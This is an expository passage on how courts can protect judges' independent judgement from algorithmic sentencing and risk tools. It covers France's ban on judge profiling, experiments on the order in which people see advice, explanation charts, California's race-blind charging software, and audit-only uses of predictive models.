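France restricts the modelling of judges. Article 33 of a justice reform law of March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of *magistrats* (judges and prosecutors) or court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban, accepting that such profiling could put pressure on judges or help litigants choose a favourable court.

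French law would probably prohibit a study like the one in Harris County, with a separate model for each magistrate, if it used the names in published judgments. The law protects individual judges from comparison, but it does not prohibit a model fitted to a whole court's decisions without the judges' identities, so a court could use one to show its judges what their colleagues usually decide.

The ban on comparing named judges may also make the influence of such advice harder to detect. Suppose one judge gives an average of 12 months for an offence and another gives 24. After the court introduces a decision model, they give 17 and 19. If they hear equal numbers of cases, the court's average is 18 months both times. Researchers without the judges' names could notice that sentences had become more alike, but to find out which judge had changed, and by how much, they would need the kind of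 comparison that the law forbids.

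## Which designs protect independent judgement?

Courts can try to protect a judge's independence by changing when she sees a model's output, what form it takes, or whether she sees it at all. There is little evidence for most of these designs. In one set of experiments, people made better judgements when they judged a case before seeing wrong advice, but they lost most of that advantage once they saw the advice. The surest way to stop a model from influencing a pending case is to use it only on completed ones, although such audits can also put pressure on judges.

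### Deciding before seeing the advice

If a judge records her decision before seeing the model's output, the output cannot anchor that first decision. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this order on 150 members of the public in Spain. The participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI system also rated the defendants. It was right about the first two, but its rating of the third contradicted the witnesses.

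Half the participants saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own. The others gave their own rating first, then saw the AI's and confirmed or changed it. In the third case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 66% of those who gave their own rating first were correct, compared with 37% of those who saw the AI's first. But when the people who had rated first went on to confirm or change the AI's rating, only 43% gave the correct answer.

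Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended with the AI's wrong rating. Another 32 ended with the correct one, so the remaining 32 must have chosen "medium". At least seven people had switched to "medium" from the correct answer, a change that a court would miss if it counted only agreement with the AI.

A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, gave a similar result. People who had already seen wrong advice rated the probability of guilt 9 or 10 points closer to that advice, on a 100-point scale, than people who had not yet seen it. But once everyone had seen the advice, the two groups did about equally well. Judging first may reduce accuracy when the AI is right. People who saw correct advice first were more accurate in the first experiment, but not in the second.

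Agudo and colleagues describe a more encouraging experiment by Green and Chen, in which people forecast whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. People were most accurate when they made a forecast before seeing the algorithm's figure and then revised it. All these participants were judging hypothetical or past cases, so the results may not carry over to judges.

A judge in a busy court may also put little thought into her first decision if she expects to see the predicted sentence a minute later. In the Chinese courts that issue deviation warnings, judges draft a judgment first but may then have to justify it to their superiors, so deciding first does little to protect their independence. A court could instead ask a judge for reasons only if she changes her first decision after seeing the advice.

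Having judges write down a sentence before they see the model's prediction would help to show what the advice changed, even if it did not protect the final decision. If a judge first writes 24 months, sees a prediction of 18 and imposes 20, the court has a record of the four-month difference.

### A spread of sentences, or no recommendation

An average sentence of 18 months across 100 similar cases could mean that almost everyone got between 16 and 20 months. It could also mean that half got 6 months, half got 30, and nobody got the "usual" sentence. A chart of all 100 sentences would show the judge how much her colleagues disagree without giving her a single number to start from.

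The evidence for showing judges a spread of past sentences is indirect. Experiments on legal decisions suggest that seeing several prominent numbers together limits anchoring, but they did not test a display of past sentences. A wide spread also gives a judge a precedent for almost any sentence, so sentencing would be less consistent.

A court that uses a risk score can show judges the prediction without a recommendation. The Kentucky study suggests that this would reduce the tool's influence, because adding a recommendation to a score that judges already knew led to about five or six extra lenient decisions per hundred at the cut-off. Omitting the recommendation would also lose any benefit from those decisions.

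McLaughlin and Spiess warn that a judge may treat a high score as a recommendation to detain even if the tool makes none. They suggest that a tool should give no advice in the cases where its estimate is least certain. The judge in the earlier example normally detains people she considers more than 25% likely to misbehave, but lowers that limit to about 17% when a tool recommends detention. If she puts one man's risk at 20% and the tool gives no advice because its own estimate is near the borderline, she releases him, as she would have done without the tool. However, she also loses the information in the tool's estimate. This result is purely theoretical.

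Leaving out the recommendation protects independent judgement much less when a model predicts judges' decisions than when it predicts a defendant's behaviour. A judge who reads that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court still has to decide how much risk to accept. If she reads that local judges would probably impose 18 months, she can adopt that as her sentence without further judgement.

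### Explaining the output

An explanation might help people recognise when to distrust a model. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a parole experiment that tested one kind of explanation, a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The 48 participants were American members of the public, not judges or parole officials. Each decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI recommendation to grant or deny parole, and 32 with both a recommendation and the chart.

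The researchers used no real AI; they set half of the recommendations to be wrong and generated the charts from random numbers. They measured automation bias as the share of decisions that matched the recommendation, whether or not it was right. The share was 58.9% without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

An agreement rate is usually a poor measure of influence, but it is more informative here because the recommendations were unrelated to the merits of the cases. A participant who ignored them would have matched about half. The extra 9 points suggest that the worthless advice changed some decisions. The chart did not clearly reduce this effect.

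The title's claim about fairness is less well supported. For each participant, the researchers measured the gap between the shares of Black and white candidates who were denied parole, regardless of which group did worse. The average gap was 27 percentage points when participants decided alone, 19 with the recommendation and 14 with the chart as well. But gaps measured this way shrink as the number of decisions grows. Someone who decided every case by tossing a coin would have an average gap of about 27 points over 8 cases, 20 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not distort their results. However, the measured gaps are so close to those from coin tossing that they are weak evidence that the charts made anyone fairer.

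The chart also made the system harder to use, lowering its usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100. Participants correctly identified the direction of the AI's bias only 60% of the time. Daish and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's help but no more accurate. Like Wisconsin's warning labels, an explanation may look like a safeguard to a court without improving decisions.

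### Removing information instead of adding advice

California has tried to protect prosecutors' judgement by initially withholding information about race. Since January 2025, state law has required a first charging decision based on a police report from which software or staff have removed that information. A prosecutor then reviews the full file, makes the final decision and documents any difference between the two decisions. The software makes no predictions or recommendations, so it is neither a decision model nor a risk score.

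The most widely used program, bc2, uses a language model to replace names and other details with neutral labels. Prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. Its developers tested the latest version on 1,067 narratives from real police reports across the United States (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*). In 3.3% of the narratives, the program left in at least one detail that the law requires it to remove.

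The developers also set bc2 to remove locations and more kinds of physical description, though the law does not require this. By this stricter standard, the first version failed on 30% of narratives and the latest on 6.7%. The developers had found in testing that the program missed terms such as "B/M", an abbreviation for a Black male, and changed it to remove them.

A reader may still be able to guess a person's race from what remains. Walia and colleagues therefore built statistical models to pick out the non-white person in a pair of arrestees from the same county.

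| Information available to the model | Correct choice |
|---|---|
| Full police report | 82% |
| After removing what the law requires | 70% |
| After also removing the extra details that bc2 targets | 63% |
| Only basic facts, such as the alleged offence | 53% |

The extra removals eliminate about 43% of the clues that the law leaves in, measured from the 53% baseline that basic facts allow. These figures assume the program removes everything it is meant to, and they depend on a language model's ratings of the reports. An experienced local prosecutor might guess better or worse than the model.

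None of this shows that charging has become fairer. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a randomised trial to compare the racial gap in charging rates with and without the redacted first review. They planned to include about 49,000 cases at five sites. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently finished, but gave no results.

Race-blind charging may have a small effect because there may be little racial bias in charging to remove. *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025) reports that data from Yolo County, an early adopter, showed no statistically significant difference in charging by race. Gaebler and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in another county. Brendon Woods, chief public defender of Alameda County, objects that the cases still come from overpoliced neighbourhoods, which redaction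 cannot change. Other public defenders want prosecutors to consider race as a reason for leniency.

The procedure also takes time and money. According to Poggio, prosecutors using the program reported spending about 20% more time on each case. San Francisco's district attorney estimated that her office would need another $1.4 million, partly to hire about seven people. Software cannot easily hide race in photographs and videos, so prosecutors either leave this material until the second review or exclude the case from the procedure.

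Having to explain any change to a first decision protects that decision, but may also distort it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues planned to check whether prosecutors would start choosing the first decision they were less likely to have to reverse. They also wanted to know whether prosecutors would feel less empathy for people whose names were hidden and charge more of them. A court that asked judges to decide before seeing a model's output would have to watch for the first problem too.

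### Access for the defence

A defence lawyer who can use the tool can catch mistakes that the judge has no time to look for. Suppose a file wrongly lists three earlier convictions instead of one. The lawyer can correct the entry, run the model again and show the court that the predicted sentence falls from 18 months to 12. Defence lawyers in Malaysia and Shanghai could not do this because they had no access to the systems there.

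The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), a framework for American agencies, advises against any system that impairs a person's right to contest a decision, unless the agency can fix the problem. Its definition of meaningful human oversight includes enough time, training and the authority to override the system. The framework offers no trial showing that these recommendations preserve independent judgement.

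Giving defence lawyers access to a prediction and its inputs is most useful for exposing wrong inputs. It is less useful against anchoring, because a lawyer who spends ten minutes disputing a prediction of 18 months also keeps the judge's attention on that number. Overworked public defenders may not have time to dispute the prediction.

### Leaving some cases unaided

A court can measure a tool's influence only if it knows what judges decide without the tool. It can find out by running the model on every case but hiding the output from judges in a randomly chosen share. Dane County did this with half the cases in its randomised trial. In 2020 it began printing the score for everyone eligible, so it no longer had a comparison group.

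A court can leave fewer than half its cases unaided, but a small court will then take longer to measure the effect of the advice. Suppose a court hears 2,000 cases a year, judges agree with the recommendation about 70% of the time when it is hidden from them, and seeing it raises agreement by 5.6 percentage points, as in Dane County. If the court leaves 10% of cases unaided, the margin of error after one year is nearly 7 points, too large to detect the effect reliably. After three years it is about 4 points. A court that leaves half its cases unaided reaches the same precision in one year. A large office can leave a smaller share unaided. In the race-blind charging trial, the site with 24,700 planned cases intended to leave only 10% under the usual procedure.

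Cases decided without the model's advice also help interrupt the feedback loop described earlier, because developers can retrain the model on decisions it did not directly influence. This protection is incomplete if judges remember what the model tended to advise in other cases.

The main objection is that some defendants go without help that others receive. This would be serious if the court knew that the advice improved decisions, but nobody can tell which group is worse off until the court compares them.

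### Using the model only for audits

Rosen and Culotta, who built the model that predicts what will happen at the next hearing, say that nobody should use it to make or influence individual decisions on bail, charging, pleas or sentencing. They want researchers, lawyers and oversight bodies to use it to look for patterns in past cases, partly because mistakes then do less harm. If a judge follows a wrong prediction of jail, a defendant may lose his freedom, whereas an auditor who sees the same mistake spends some time reading a file that turns out to be in order.

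In the domestic abuse case described earlier, the model gave a 0.995 probability of a stay-away order, but the court could not make one without information about the victim. Although the model's advice would have been useless to the judge, an auditor could ask whether the police had left the information out of their report or somebody had failed to pass it on, and whether the same thing was happening in other cases.

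In another domestic abuse case, the model put the probability of such an order at 0.97, and again the court made none. Nobody had brought the defendant to court, which Rosen and Culotta say can happen when a defendant is already in jail. In both cases the useful discovery was about how the court works. This use also works with a model that is right only some of the time, as theirs is, because somebody reads the file before drawing a conclusion.

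An audit can also look for unusually harsh decisions. Members of the American Civil Liberties Union and three other organisations built a model from about 57,000 federal sentences, according to Government Technology. It estimates the usual sentence from facts that judges ought to consider, such as the offence and any mandatory minimum. The researchers flagged a sentence as especially long if it was longer than 90% of those in cases with the same relevant facts. They flagged 6% of the sentences, or roughly 3,400.

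A flag is a reason to read the file, but it does not prove injustice, because the judge may have had a good reason that the data do not record. The method also misses harshness that all judges share.

The researchers then built a second model to predict which defendants would receive an especially long sentence, using facts that should not matter, such as race, gender and the time of the hearing. Given one defendant who received such a sentence and one who did not, it would rank the first higher 64% of the time. The model goes beyond an audit because they designed it for use before sentencing, hoping to prevent harsh sentences. But one of them, Aaron Horowitz, told Government Technology, "We're not so sure that this algorithm will or should be used."

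Their wish to act before sentencing points to the main weakness of audits, which is that they can come too late to help the defendant. How much this matters depends on the decision. The case with the missing victim information had ten hearings, so someone who noticed the problem after the first could have helped fix it before the second. Under one proposal, defendants could use the federal model's results to argue for a shorter sentence. But someone who has spent three weeks in jail because of a bad bail decision cannot get those weeks back. A court could shorten the delay by auditing decisions the same day, but the sooner an audit follows the decision, the more it resembles a warning.

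Audits can also push judges to conform. McLaughlin and Spiess name the wish to avoid audits as one reason people follow recommendations. A judge in an audit-only system does not see the prediction, but she usually knows what her colleagues do. If she expects questions about every unusual sentence, she can avoid them by giving the usual one, even when she has a good reason to depart from it. This pressure is greatest if the auditors can affect her career.

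The pressure on judges to avoid standing out is a good reason to limit what auditors do with the results, but a weak reason to show judges the predictions instead, since seeing them would add to that pressure. Auditors could report patterns across many cases without naming individual judges, though this would make it harder to correct one judge's bad habits. They could also read a random sample of ordinary decisions alongside the unusual ones. Judges would then have less reason to avoid standing out, and auditors might find mistakes that judges share and the model cannot flag.
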